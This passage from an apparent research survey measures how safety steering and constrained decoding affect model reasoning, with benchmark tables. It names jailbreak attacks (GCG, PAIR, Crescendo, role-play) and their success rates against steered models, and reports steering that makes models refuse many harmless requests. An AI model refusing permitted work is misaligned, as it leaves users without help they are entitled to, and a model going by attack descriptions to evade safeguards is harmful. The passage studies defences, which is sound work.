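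When a model already followed the format, enforcing it changed little or nothing. The more consistent gains came from ruling out impossible answers. The answer to a last-letter puzzle with four names must have four letters, and limiting the answer field to exactly four letters raised Llama3-8B's accuracy from 53.6 to 71.0 percent, the largest such gain in the study. In one case the model listed the letters o, y, a and a but then wrote "oya", and the constraint made it supply the missing letter. Gains like this depend on knowing something about the right answer in advance, and a rule against harmful content rarely provides such knowledge.

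The same experiments show that the output format can greatly reduce accuracy even when both runs use a mask. Llama3-8B solved 2.0 percent of the last-letter puzzles when it had to reason inside a JSON field, and 71.0 percent when it reasoned in prose and gave only the answer in JSON. Without any mask it solved none of them in JSON, so the mask didn't cause the low score. The difference was much smaller on GSM8K, where the two formats scored 71.8 and 77.8 percent respectively.

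The prompt and the required format therefore explain most of the loss when the output format lets the model write out its reasoning. In those cases, the mask lowered accuracy by a point or two on average in Lee's tests and not at all in Nguyen's, though some losses were much larger, such as when GPT-5.4-nano wrote XML. The mask matters far more when the format has no place for reasoning, because without the mask the model could still reason despite the format. A developer can often fix this by adding a field for reasoning. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) cites a causal analysis that found no effect of output format in 43 of 48 scenarios. Its own results showed that the same format could have no effect on strong models but severely harm weaker ones.

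### Constraints on content

Safety rules usually limit what a model may write about, and a few small experiments test something closer to this than the JSON tests do. Nguyen and colleagues forced some models to begin their reasoning with "Let's think step by step", a phrase that often improves accuracy. On AIME 2026, three models gained between 1.1 and 2.4 points, which is less than the spread between runs. Qwen3.5-4B fell from 62.2 to 55.6 percent, a loss only slightly larger than the spread, so it may not replicate. Still, it would have been hard to predict from the phrase alone that it could hurt this model and not the others.

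Zhou (2026), in *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing*, constrained how a model criticised its own mistakes. Qwen3-8B attempted 100 difficult questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. After each wrong answer, it wrote a critique and tried again, up to five attempts. The critique was free prose in one condition, while in the other a mask made the model choose one of five error labels and add a rule for correcting the error.

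Accuracy fell from 50 to 38 percent under the constraint, which turned 23 right answers wrong and 11 wrong answers right. If the constraint had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 6 percent of the time (p ≈ 0.06), so the result is suggestive at best.

In 96 of the 100 first critiques, the model chose the label for a formatting mistake, and on 58 questions it repeated that diagnosis at every attempt. The list of labels gave it an easy but useless explanation for its failures. A prompt with the same five labels but no mask might have performed just as badly, but Zhou compared only the free and fully constrained versions.

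The most direct evidence on safety constraints comes from the film-review test by Nguyen and colleagues, in which models lost 5.6 to 9.2 points of accuracy when they had to use substitutes for "Positive" and "Negative". The most accurate model's error rate rose from 5.4 to 14.2 percent. A mask that permitted only the two original words changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points, so the loss came from banning those words and not from masking itself.

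The prompt still called for the two banned words, so the models had no warning that the decoder would block them. This is realistic for a word filter, because users usually don't know which words the developer has banned, but it would be a flaw in a matched comparison. The test needed only one-word answers from models of up to 4 billion parameters, so it can't show what happens when a model needs a banned word halfway through a proof.

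### Reasoning freely and constraining the answer

The best-supported remedy is to leave the reasoning unconstrained and apply the mask only to the final answer. *CRANE* gives a theoretical reason for this. A model has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a limited chain of dependent steps before it writes a token. If the grammar permits only a short answer, the model can't solve problems that need a longer chain. Writing out the reasoning allows a longer chain, because the model can use each intermediate result in its next pass. The method in *CRANE* adds rules to the grammar that permit reasoning before the answer, and it improved accuracy by up to 10 points on two symbolic reasoning tests.

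Tam and colleagues tried a simple version they call NL-to-Format, in which the model answers in prose and a second call converts the prose into the required format. When Lee and colleagues tested it on their open-weight models, it clearly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format and clearly lowered it in two. It also roughly doubled the number of tokens.

Reddy and colleagues use a similar method, draft-conditioned decoding, in which the model writes an unconstrained draft and then produces the masked output with the draft in its input. The draft makes the required tokens more likely, so the mask changes less. Over six models and four tests, average accuracy rose from 32.9 to 43.5 percent, but the recovery was incomplete. On MATH-500, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 47.6 percent under the mask alone, 58.6 percent with a draft, and 76.0 percent in plain prose.

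*Thinking Before Constraining* (2026), an earlier paper by Nguyen and colleagues, introduced InWriting, a version that needs only one call. The model reasons without a mask until it produces a trigger token, which in their later experiments is the token that would normally end the response. The decoder then switches the mask on, and the model writes a short JSON object with its answer.

The switch itself added fewer than 15 tokens per answer. Most of the extra tokens come from the reasoning, because models tend to write more in prose. On GSM8K, Qwen3.5-9B averaged 285 tokens and 93.9 percent accuracy with InWriting, compared with 184 tokens and 91.9 percent when it reasoned inside JSON. Adding worked examples to the prompt helped ordinary prose answers but lowered accuracy with both InWriting and NL-to-Format, perhaps because the prompts were not tailored to either method.

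This approach suits tool calls, because an agent can reason freely before the mask restricts its final command. It works poorly for rules about content, because the mask is off while the model writes most of its text. A developer who wants to keep dangerous instructions from users would have to hide the reasoning trace or check it another way.

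## How much reasoning ability does activation steering cost?

Activation steering changes the numbers a model computes with, so it can disrupt the model's calculations as well as change its wording. Published losses range from less than a point to almost the entire score. Light steering usually lowers multiple-choice scores only slightly, but steering strong enough to make a model refuse most dangerous requests has made it much worse at arithmetic.

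### How to make a steering vector

Contrastive activation addition and similar methods take the difference between a model's average activations on two sets of examples, such as formal and casual answers. The developer can then scale this steering vector to length one:

$$d = \mu^+ - \mu^-, \qquad d^* = \frac{d}{\lVert d \rVert}$$

Here $\mu^+$ is the average activation for the formal answers and $\mu^-$ the average for the casual ones. Real activations have thousands of coordinates, but this example uses two. If the formal answers average (4, 3) and the casual answers average (1, −1), the difference is (3, 4). Dividing it by its length, 5, gives $d^*$ = (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying an activation by $d^*$ coordinate by coordinate and adding the results measures how much formality the activation contains. For the activation (2, 1), that gives 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.

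Some methods instead use principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the recorded activations vary most. If the examples differ more in topic than in formality, PCA may return a vector for topic when the developer wants one for formality.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a long list, each with its own direction. It doesn't need contrasting examples. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one with 24,576 features, 32 of them active at a time, on Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. To find features that control refusal, they asked the model for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail, which it refused to write, and listed the 52 features active on at least two tokens of the refusal. They then turned up each feature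 separately on 250 test prompts and chose the one that raised refusals most.

### How to apply it

The table applies three common operations to the activation (2, 1) from the example.

| Operation | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Addition at strength 5 | $x' = x + 5d^*$ | (5, 5) |
| Projection removal | $x' = x - (x \cdot d^*)\,d^*$ | (0.8, −0.6) |
| Clamping at 10 | $x' = x + (10 - z)\,w$ | (6.8, 7.4) |

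Clamping sets one autoencoder feature to a chosen value. In its formula, $z$ is the feature's current activation and $w$ is its direction. The example treats formality as a feature, so $z$ is 2 and $w$ is (0.6, 0.8). The formula holds if the program also adds back any part of the activation that the autoencoder failed to reproduce, as O'Brien and colleagues do.

Addition shifts every activation by the same amount. Removal and clamping set the trait to a fixed value, so the shift depends on how much of the trait was already there. This makes clamping risky for harmless tasks. A refusal feature should be close to zero on a maths problem, so clamping it at 12 moves the activation by nearly 12 units, more than it would move an activation from a text that is already a refusal. Most set-ups repeat the operation at every token, so steering acts on every line of a long solution.

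### Why unrelated abilities can suffer

Steering can damage an unrelated ability that uses the same directions. Suppose a later layer reads a running total from the first coordinate of the example. Adding 5 units of formality changes the total it reads from 2 to 5. A quantity stored along (0.8, −0.6), at right angles to the steering vector, stays at 1.

Real models probably can't keep all their features at right angles to each other, because they seem to represent more features than their activations have dimensions. Researchers call this superposition. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, offer it as a possible reason steering one behaviour changes others, but haven't shown that it is the cause.

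Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, measure the overlap directly. They find the direction $d_{\text{cap}}$ in which a small nudge would most increase the logit of the right answer relative to a wrong one, averaged over many test questions. They then take the cosine of its angle to the steering vector $v$, ignoring the sign:

$$\text{overlap} = |\cos(v, d_{\text{cap}})|$$

A score near zero means a small amount of steering should barely affect the choice of answer. A high score means interference, but the formula drops the sign, so the score doesn't show whether the steering will help or hurt.

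Strong steering can do harm even when the steering direction is at right angles to the information the model needs, because it can push activations outside the range that later layers were trained on. Most current models also rescale activations to a standard size before each layer uses them. In the example, the component at right angles to formality is about 45 percent of the activation's length before steering and about 2 percent after the developer adds 50 units of formality. Rescaling therefore makes that component very small, though the information in it is still present.

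If this reasoning is right, steering should do little harm at low strength, and then performance should fall steeply as strength increases. Soo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions*, found this pattern in Gemma-2-2B with four methods of making the steering vector. Scores on MMLU and its harder successor MMLU-Pro stayed near the baseline below a strength of 50, fell sharply between 50 and 150, and then approached zero. Guessing would earn 25 percent on MMLU, so a model scoring near zero was presumably no longer giving usable answers. The vectors made the model angry, evangelical or conspiratorial, which suggests that the pattern isn't specific to safety steering. The test used only five MMLU questions per subject, which is enough to detect a collapse but not a drop of one or two points.

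### A large loss in Phi-3 Mini

O'Brien and colleagues measured the clearest loss when they clamped their refusal feature at 10 and at 12. They measured refusals on XSTest and on Wild Guard, a collection of harmful and harmless requests, with the harmful ones often hidden in role-play or hypothetical stories. All figures are percentages.

| Phi-3 Mini | Harmful requests refused (Wild Guard) | Harmless requests refused (Wild Guard) | Harmless requests refused (XSTest) | MMLU | GSM8K |
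|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 58.3 | 6.0 | 21.6 | 68.8 | 82.5 |
| Safety system prompt | 69.5 | 18.1 | 55.2 | 68.0 | 83.5 |
| Feature clamped at 10 | 90.7 | 40.6 | 36.4 | 58.6 | 70.0 |
| Feature clamped at 12 | 96.0 | 68.4 | 45.6 | 36.0 | 35.6 |

Raising the clamp from 10 to 12 made the model refuse about 5 percent more of the harmful requests and halved its GSM8K score. It also removed about three quarters of the model's advantage over guessing on MMLU, where guessing earns 25 percent.

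The steered model scored lower because it answered questions incorrectly, not because it refused them. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals in any of the benchmark answers. One problem was to find the number of empty units in a building with 15 floors of 8 units each, three quarters of them occupied. The correct answer is 30, but the steered model answered 270, more than twice the building's total of 120 units. On MMLU, it chose option C far more often than it should have, and its accuracy fell in every subject category, including mathematics.

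Their control experiments suggest that the damage comes from this way of steering and not from a special conflict between refusal and reasoning. Passing activations through the autoencoder without clamping any features left GSM8K accuracy at 85.7 percent, slightly above the original model's, so the autoencoder itself wasn't responsible. Clamping a feature that makes the model talk about Western philosophy could lower accuracy even further than clamping the refusal feature did, and it led the model to claim that Alan Turing created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles.

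Another experiment multiplied the refusal feature's activation instead of clamping it. This should not affect questions that don't activate the feature, since any multiple of zero is zero. Multiplying by 100 left benchmark scores unchanged, but MMLU accuracy dropped sharply once the factor passed 500. This suggests that the refusal feature is slightly active even on ordinary exam questions, which would happen if refusal and other abilities shared directions.

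### How the loss grows with strength

O'Brien and colleagues also clamped a refusal feature in Llama 3.1 8B at a range of values, which aren't comparable with those for Phi-3 Mini.

| Clamp (Llama 3.1 8B) | Harmful requests refused (Wild Guard) | Harmless requests refused (Wild Guard) | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8 | 3.1 | 68.0 | 78.9 |
| 1.0 | 67.5 | 5.4 | 66.8 | 83.9 |
| 1.5 | 72.8 | 6.9 | 65.6 | 81.4 |
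| 2.0 | 76.5 | 8.5 | 63.4 | 76.6 |
| 2.5 | 80.0 | 11.9 | 59.1 | 60.7 |
| 3.0 | 82.2 | 16.2 | 53.1 | 7.1 |
| 4.0 | 84.5 | 25.0 | 40.0 | 0.4 |

Raising the clamp to 1.5 increased refusals of harmful requests by 13 percentage points, with no loss on GSM8K and a small loss on MMLU. Further increases added fewer and fewer refusals and reduced accuracy more. Going from 2.5 to 3.0 raised the refusal rate by about 2 points and lowered GSM8K accuracy by more than 50.

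MMLU accuracy declined much more gradually than accuracy on the word problems. At a clamp of 3.0, the model still answered more than half the MMLU questions correctly but solved almost none of the word problems. One likely reason is that errors build up over the steps of a written solution.

The steering strength a developer needs depends on the attack. O'Brien and colleagues tested Phi-3 Mini against GCG, an attack that adds a computed string of characters to a harmful request to make the model begin its reply by agreeing. Clamping two refusal features at only 4 cut the attack's success rate from 53.8 to 13.0 percent, and the steered model scored 84.5 percent on GSM8K. But they computed the strings against the unsteered model, so an attacker who could target the steered model might succeed more often.

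PAIR is an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request until it works. Clamping one feature at 4 lowered PAIR's success rate only from 91.4 to 86.9 percent. Lowering it to about 10 percent required a clamp of 12, which also reduced the GSM8K score to 35.6 percent. Light steering may therefore protect against one attack with little loss of reasoning ability, yet do almost nothing against another.

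### Asking the model instead

A developer can also put a safety instruction in the system prompt, the text a model reads before each conversation. O'Brien and colleagues told Phi-3 Mini to avoid harmful or misleading content and to stop engaging with users who kept pressing it to break its rules. The prompt barely changed scores on MMLU or GSM8K, but the model refused only 69.5 percent of the harmful Wild Guard requests, compared with 90.7 percent at a clamp of 10.

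Whether the prompt or the clamps cause more over-refusal depends on the test. With the prompt, the model refused 55.2 percent of harmless requests on XSTest, more than under either clamp, but 18.1 percent on Wild Guard, far fewer than under either clamp.

The system prompt also seemed to work well against Crescendo, an attack that leads the model towards a harmful request over as many as ten turns. The attack succeeded in 29.4 percent of conversations with the prompt and 32.6 percent with the feature clamped at 12. But in a separate run with the same prompt, it succeeded in 71.2 percent, which O'Brien and colleagues take as a sign of how hard it is to use a language model as a judge. We can't tell from these figures which method resists the attack better.

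Prompting did better than steering in a broader comparison. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested control of personality, sentiment and style in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Their overall score, from 0 to 4, combines how well an answer shows the intended trait, how well it follows the user's instruction, and how fluent it is. On Gemma-2-9B, a plain prompt scored 3.10, while three kinds of steering vector scored between 1.11 and 2.56.

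Much of that gap comes from very specific targets, such as making the model use the word "hooray". For broad targets, such as greater enthusiasm, the two better steering methods scored about as well as the prompt on Gemma-2-9B. Refusing dangerous requests is closer to a broad target, so the overall scores may exaggerate prompting's advantage for safety. The benchmark's main scores also don't measure reasoning accuracy.

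Prompting is still a sensible baseline for any claim about steering. On Phi-3 Mini, the prompt raised refusals of harmful requests by 11 points without measurably reducing arithmetic performance. Light clamping had about the same effect on Llama. Whether steering is worth the lost reasoning ability matters mainly when a developer wants a larger change than a prompt can produce.

### Small losses in SteeringSafety

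Siu and colleagues found much smaller effects on reasoning. They applied five steering methods to Gemma-2-2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B to change refusal, reduce hallucination (false or unsupported statements) or reduce bias, and measured the side effects on many other behaviours. Their main measure is the root mean square of the changes in score, so gains and losses both increase it.

Reasoning scores changed by less than 2 points on this measure, and the average across the three models was 0.8 to 1.1 points, depending on the target. Most of the change was for the worse, so it wasn't just noise around zero. Reasoning was still more stable than most of what the experiments measured. Social behaviours, such as flattering the user, changed by 12.9 points on average in the same refusal experiments.

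Siu and colleagues selected steering settings by a rule that partly guarantees small side effects. Before testing a setting, they measured how far it changed the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary instructions, and discarded it if the KL divergence was above 0.1. No setting passed for one combination of method, model and target. When they removed the filter, side effects across all the behaviours often more than doubled for refusal and hallucination steering.

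This is a reasonable way to choose a setting for a product, but the result describes only steering chosen to leave ordinary output nearly unchanged. Several of the methods also barely changed the behaviour they targeted, and including them lowers the average side effect.

The tests could also easily have missed a loss in reasoning ability. The main reasoning score came from GPQA and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Both are multiple-choice, and the model had to answer with a single token, without writing out its reasoning. A separate test of reasoning over long documents found no change larger than 6.1 points. But Llama scored only 26.1 percent on it without steering, about the same as guessing among four options, so it had almost no accuracy above chance to lose. Models this small may also score near chance on GPQA.

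SteeringSafety's refusal experiments only weakened refusal, so they don't measure how much reasoning ability a model loses when it is steered to be more cautious. Siu and colleagues didn't test strengthening refusal because earlier work had found that it makes models refuse everything. The Llama results at low clamps suggest that this isn't inevitable, since the model refused many more harmful requests while still answering most harmless ones.

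### Similar control at different costs

Ding and colleagues used nearly the opposite rule. For each method, they picked the steering strength that gave the most control over the target behaviours on separate calibration questions, then kept it fixed. To pass their tests, a method had to control the behaviour, preserve scores on four general benchmarks including MMLU, and still work when the prompt changed.

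On refusal, they compared contrastive activation addition with inference-time intervention, an earlier method for making answers more truthful. Contrastive activation addition preserved general ability well enough to pass on all four models, while inference-time intervention failed on all four. The two methods usually differed little in how well they controlled refusal. On Llama-2-13B-Chat, both raised accuracy on the refusal questions from 68 to 76 percent. Two interventions can therefore change a behaviour by the same amount but harm other abilities to different degrees.

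Ding and colleagues found that this difference in lost ability was consistent with their overlap measure, although they examined only a few cases. They also found that two PCA-based methods lowered general ability more than contrastive activation addition did. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, those methods also slightly reduced accuracy on the refusal questions, so the greater loss of ability did not come with better control.

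None of the eight combinations of model and method passed the test of control over refusal, which required a high score, a clear improvement and stable results. Contrastive activation addition did little harm to benchmark performance in these experiments, but it wasn't reliable. The benchmarks were again multiple-choice, so they may have missed damage to longer reasoning.

### Can developers predict the side effects?

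If shared directions cause the damage, comparing steering vectors might predict it. Ong and colleagues tested this with their 67 behaviours. They steered Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B towards each behaviour they could reliably control, and a judge model scored the answers on all 67. Between 33 and 50 percent of the pairs of behaviours they tested showed a significant side effect.

The similarity between two steering vectors explained at most 23 percent of the variation in these side effects. One reason is that side effects often aren't symmetric. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Similarity is the same in either order, so it can't predict this difference. Low similarity to the refusal vector also wasn't evidence that a steering vector was safe.

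Random steering vectors moved the scores by only about 0.007 points on a four-point scale, compared with 0.20 to 0.25 for a typical significant side effect. Ong and colleagues kept the steering weak enough that the text didn't break down. At those strengths, the side effects must depend on the vector's direction and not just its strength.

About 64 percent of the variation followed a single pattern, in which the model became either more elaborate or more terse. A model that writes less may skip reasoning steps it needs. Ong and colleagues scored behaviours rather than whether answers were correct, so their results don't show whether this happens.

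The paper's forecasting method works better than comparing vectors. It uses unsteered text to learn how a change at one layer affects activations four or five layers later. Simple classifiers, called probes, then estimate which behaviours the changed activations would express. For the large side effects it flagged, the method correctly predicted whether a behaviour would increase or decrease in 68 to 78 percent of cases. The method can help decide what to test, but it makes too many errors to replace testing.

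### Why the results disagree

Steering strength explains much of the gap between the large and small losses. The choice of model can't explain it, since both O'Brien and colleagues and Siu and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B. Clamping a single feature at 1.0 lowered Llama's MMLU score by about a point, similar to the changes in SteeringSafety, while clamping it at 3.0 lowered the score by 15 points. A filter that rejects large changes in output would tend to keep settings like the lower clamp and discard those like the higher one.

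How much reasoning ability a model loses probably also depends on whether steering weakens or strengthens a behaviour. Removing a trait shifts an activation only by as much of the trait as the activation already contains, which may be very little on an exam question. Clamping a feature at a high value shifts nearly every activation a long way. Small losses from weakening a behaviour are therefore not evidence that strengthening it would cause equally small losses. No experiment here isolates this effect, because the studies also differ in steering strength and method.

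Damage from steering may not show up on every type of test. O'Brien and colleagues tried a second refusal feature in Llama. At a clamp of 2.5, it made the model refuse 76.5 percent of harmful Wild Guard requests, the same share as the feature in the table at 2.0. MMLU scores were also close, at 62.0 and 63.4 percent, but the model scored 38.9 percent on GSM8K with the second feature, compared with 76.6 percent with the first. A developer who checked only refusals and MMLU could choose the second feature and lose about 38 points on GSM8K.

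## Can steering only when needed avoid the cost?

Selective steering can avoid most of the average loss in capability if the test that switches it on recognises harmless text correctly. In the best published results, scores on harmless tasks stay within about three points of the unsteered model's. When the test is wrong, the loss can be severe. One selective method scored zero on two sets of maths problems, and another reduced accuracy more than steering every token would have.

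### The arithmetic of a gate

A gate is a test that turns steering on or off. If it fires on a share $f$ of harmless prompts, and steering lowers accuracy by $L$ points on the prompts it reaches, then

$$\text{average loss} = f \times L$$

O'Brien and colleagues tested two main clamps on Phi-3 Mini, and the lighter one lowered the model's GSM8K score by 12.5 points. If a gate applied that clamp to only 2 percent of harmless prompts, the average loss would be 0.02 × 12.5 = 0.25 points, which is too small to detect on most benchmarks.

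All of that loss comes from the misjudged prompts. Out of 100 harmless prompts, two are answered by a model that is 12.5 points less accurate, and the other 98 are unaffected. False alarms probably aren't random, because a gate for dangerous content is more likely to fire on questions about poisons, explosives or computer security. A toxicologist could therefore get the weakened model every day, while most users never do.

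The formula also assumes that steering harms the misjudged prompts as much as prompts in general. If steering makes the model refuse them, $L$ equals the model's entire accuracy. For a model that normally gets 82.5 percent right, a 2 percent false-alarm rate would then lower average accuracy by 1.65 percentage points.

If a gate that acts on single tokens fired by mistake on 2 percent of them, independently, about 98 percent of 200-token solutions would contain at least one steered token. A low false-alarm rate isn't enough to protect a long solution, so the mistaken shifts also have to be small.

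### A gate on the prompt

Conditional activation steering, or CAST, dates from 2024 and uses the simplest kind of gate. The developer extracts a refusal vector $v$ and a separate condition vector $c$, which points towards the activations that harmful prompts produce. Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, write methods of this kind as

$$h' = h + \alpha\, g(h)\, v$$

where $h$ is the activation and $g$ is the gate. In CAST, $g$ is 1 if the cosine similarity between $h$ and $c$ exceeds a threshold, and 0 otherwise. With a threshold of 0.3, a prompt that scores 0.29 gets no steering and one that scores 0.31 gets all of it. Developers can also combine conditions, for example to steer if a prompt concerns either weapons or fraud.

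*AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested CAST on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and all three scored zero on both GSM8K and MATH500, a set of competition problems. Sheng and colleagues attribute these scores to the gate, which they say classified maths problems as harmful and triggered refusals. Llama 3.1 8B still answered 90.0 percent of the harmless requests in XSTest with CAST, compared with 92.4 percent without it, so checking only for over-refusal on XSTest would have missed the failure.

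This failure doesn't seem inherent to CAST. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2026) used CAST to reduce toxic language in Qwen 2.5 7B, which scored 74.3 percent on MMLU with CAST and 74.2 percent without it. The paper considered only settings that lowered the MMLU score by at most 3 percent of its original value, which would have ruled out a gate that turned steering on for every exam question. CAST can therefore have almost no effect on task performance, but the developer has to tune the gate on the kinds of harmless text the model will process.

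### A steering vector that vanishes on harmless prompts

Sheng and colleagues' own method, AlphaSteer, has no threshold. It computes a different steering vector for each activation by multiplying the activation by a learned matrix $\Delta$:

$$h' = h + \lambda \Delta h$$

The aim is for $\Delta h$ to be close to zero for harmless prompts and close to the refusal vector for harmful ones. The developer collects activations from many harmless prompts and finds their null space, the directions in which they have almost no component. A projection matrix $P$ keeps only the part of an activation that lies in this null space. The developer then fits a second matrix, $\tilde\Delta$, that maps the projected activations of harmful prompts to the refusal vector, and sets $\Delta = \tilde\Delta P$.

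Suppose activations have two coordinates, and harmless prompts produce only activations whose second coordinate is zero, such as (4, 0) and (7, 0). Then $P$ sets the first coordinate to zero. A harmless activation becomes (0, 0), while a harmful one at (3, 2) becomes (0, 2), which $\tilde\Delta$ can turn into the refusal vector. Raising the steering strength $\lambda$ doesn't affect harmless prompts, because any multiple of zero is zero.

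In practice, harmless activations have at least a small component in nearly every direction. Sheng and colleagues treat the smallest components as zero, so the method still steers harmless activations slightly. The protection also depends on the sample of harmless activations. If it contained no organic chemistry, a question on that subject might have a sizeable component in a direction the developer had treated as empty, and the method would steer it.

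The table compares AlphaSteer with CAST and with adding the refusal vector to every prompt. The last column is the share of jailbreaks (attempts to trick the model into answering a harmful request) that failed, averaged over seven kinds of attack. All figures are percentages.

| Model and method | GSM8K | MATH500 | Harmless XSTest requests answered | Jailbreaks resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no steering | 81 | 45 | 92.4 | 48.0 |
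| Llama, refusal vector on every prompt | 65 | 37 | 4.0 | 100 |
| Llama, CAST | 0 | 0 | 90.0 | 80.6 |
| Llama, AlphaSteer | 84 | 46 | 91.2 | 91.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no steering | 96 | 67 | 97.2 | 20.6 |
| Qwen, refusal vector on every prompt | 1 | 2 | 71.6 | 100 |
| Qwen, CAST | 0 | 0 | 93.6 | 67.3 |
| Qwen, AlphaSteer | 95 | 65 | 95.6 | 97.3 |

AlphaSteer kept nearly all the protection of constant steering and avoided almost all of its performance loss. The maths scores are all whole percentages, which suggests samples of about 100 questions. Llama's three-point gain and Qwen's one- and two-point losses could therefore easily be noise, but the difference between 95 and 1 percent on Qwen is too large to be chance.

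### Correcting only what falls below a floor

Activation capping leaves an activation alone unless its projection on a chosen direction falls too low. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, use a direction that tracks how closely a model is keeping to its usual character as a helpful assistant. They had models answer questions in 275 roles, such as a ghost, a bard and a consultant, and subtracted the average activation in those roles from the average when the model answered as itself. A low projection on this axis means that the model has drifted towards some other character, which makes harmful answers more likely. With $v$ as the axis (scaled to length one) and $\tau$ as the floor, the rule is

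$$h' = h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

where $\langle h, v\rangle$ is the projection of the activation on the axis. With a floor of 5, a projection of 2 rises by 3, and a projection of 7 stays where it is.

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, also test each token's projection against a threshold, but they move the projections below it further. Their target method sets every projection $\rho$ below the threshold $m$ to one fixed value. Their mirror method reflects each of these projections across the threshold by adding $2\alpha(m - \rho)$. The table shows the result with a threshold of 5, a target of 10 and $\alpha = 1$.

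| Projection before | After capping | After target method | After mirror method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 8 |
| 4.9 | 5 | 10 | 5.1 |
| 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Capping is the mirror method with $\alpha$ set to one half. Both barely move a token that falls just short of the threshold, so misjudging such a token does little harm. The target method moves the same token by more than five units.

### What capping cost

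Lu and colleagues tested capping on Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B with 1,100 jailbreaks that ask the model to play a harmful character. Capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60 percent. Without steering, such jailbreaks succeeded 65 to 89 percent of the time across the paper's three models, so roughly a quarter to a third would still succeed after a reduction of this size.

Capping caused no overall loss across IFEval, MMLU-Pro, GSM8K and EQ-Bench (a test of emotional intelligence). Lu and colleagues chose the setting by adding up the percentage changes on the four tests, so a gain on one can offset a loss on another.

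Lu and colleagues also chose the setting using the same jailbreaks and benchmarks that they report. They tried four floors and many ranges of layers, then picked the combination that best balanced safety and ability. The best result from such a search is usually partly due to luck. With 1,000 GSM8K questions and 1,400 from MMLU-Pro, luck could hide a loss of a point or two, but it couldn't produce a 60 percent drop in harmful answers. The only separate check was a handful of case studies, in which they replayed troubling conversations with capping switched on. In one, unsteered Llama had encouraged a user's suicidal thoughts, while the capped model recognised the user's distress and suggested contacting other people.

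The floor is roughly the projection of an average assistant answer, so capping must act on many ordinary answers. It probably reduces performance only a little because those corrections are small. The choice of benchmarks also makes capping look better. Lu and colleagues found that coding questions and practical requests keep a model near the assistant end of the axis, while requests for a particular authorial voice, emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own nature push it away. Among harmless users, a novelist who wants a convincing villain may lose the most, and none of the four benchmarks tests fiction.

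### When the threshold misjudges neutral text

Herbster and colleagues test more cleanly whether steering lowers task performance, because they chose their settings by how well the model showed the desired trait and how coherent its text was, without using MMLU scores. They gave Llama 3.3 70B hostile system prompts, instructing it either to conceal a mistake, such as overlooking a security hole in a code review, or to be dismissive towards people in distress. They then steered the model back towards honesty or compassion, and a judge model scored the answers from 0 to 100. The unsteered model scored 82.2 percent on MMLU.

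| Llama 3.3 70B | Honesty score | MMLU change (points) | Compassion score | MMLU change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile prompt, no steering | 24 | – | 25 | – |
| Same vector added to every token | 75 | −13 | 78 | −7 |
| Target method | 77 | −16 | 75 | −4 |
| Mirror method | 62 | −3 | 71 | 0 |

Under honesty steering, the target method reduced general ability more than adding the vector to every token did. Herbster and colleagues traced this to the threshold, which they had set by comparing honest and dishonest answers that did not resemble exam questions. On Llama, tokens from neutral text fell near or below the threshold, so the target method moved them to its "honest" value. The mirror method used the same threshold and misclassified the same tokens, but it moved the borderline ones much less. On Qwen3.6-27B, the target method preserved general ability under honesty steering,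 so the problem depends on where a model represents neutral text.

Some of the mirror method's advantage comes from weaker control, since it raised the honesty score only to 62, but that doesn't explain all of it. On MASK, a separate benchmark that tests whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, the mirror method raised honesty from 53.6 to 75.5 percent. Adding the vector to every token raised it only slightly more, to 77.1 percent, with about four times the loss on MMLU.

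Selective steering also reduced repetition, a kind of damage that MMLU doesn't measure. Over ten-turn conversations with a distressed user, uniform steering made the model repeat itself more and more, while the mirror method kept repetition within each answer stable. None of the methods slowed generation measurably.

### Scaling the dose

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues address the neutral-text problem by training their gate on neutral text. Their method, dynamically scaled activation steering, can adjust any existing steering method. For each token's activation $t$, a simple classifier estimates the probability $g(t)$ that it belongs to unwanted text rather than to a control set of neutral sentences. If $T(t)$ is the fully steered activation, the result is a mixture:

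$$t' = (1 - g(t))\,t + g(t)\,T(t)$$

If full steering would move an activation by 5 units and the classifier gives a probability of 0.1, the activation moves by 0.5 units. A classifier that can't distinguish the two kinds of text will give probabilities near one half everywhere, so all text is steered at about half strength.

The comparison uses, for each method, the setting that reduced toxic language most without lowering MMLU by more than 3 percent of its original value or raising perplexity by more than 5 percent. Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts ordinary text. In the table, "contrastive addition" means contrastive activation addition, either applied to every token or scaled by the gate. All figures are percentages.

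| Method | Toxicity, Qwen 2.5 7B | MMLU, Qwen 2.5 7B | Toxicity, Gemma 2 2B | MMLU, Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 29.4 | 74.2 | 18.5 | 53.1 |
| CAST | 11.1 | 74.3 | 14.1 | 53.1 |
| AlphaSteer | 16.3 | 72.7 | 6.9 | 52.9 |
| Contrastive addition, every token | 14.2 | 73.1 | 4.5 | 51.8 |
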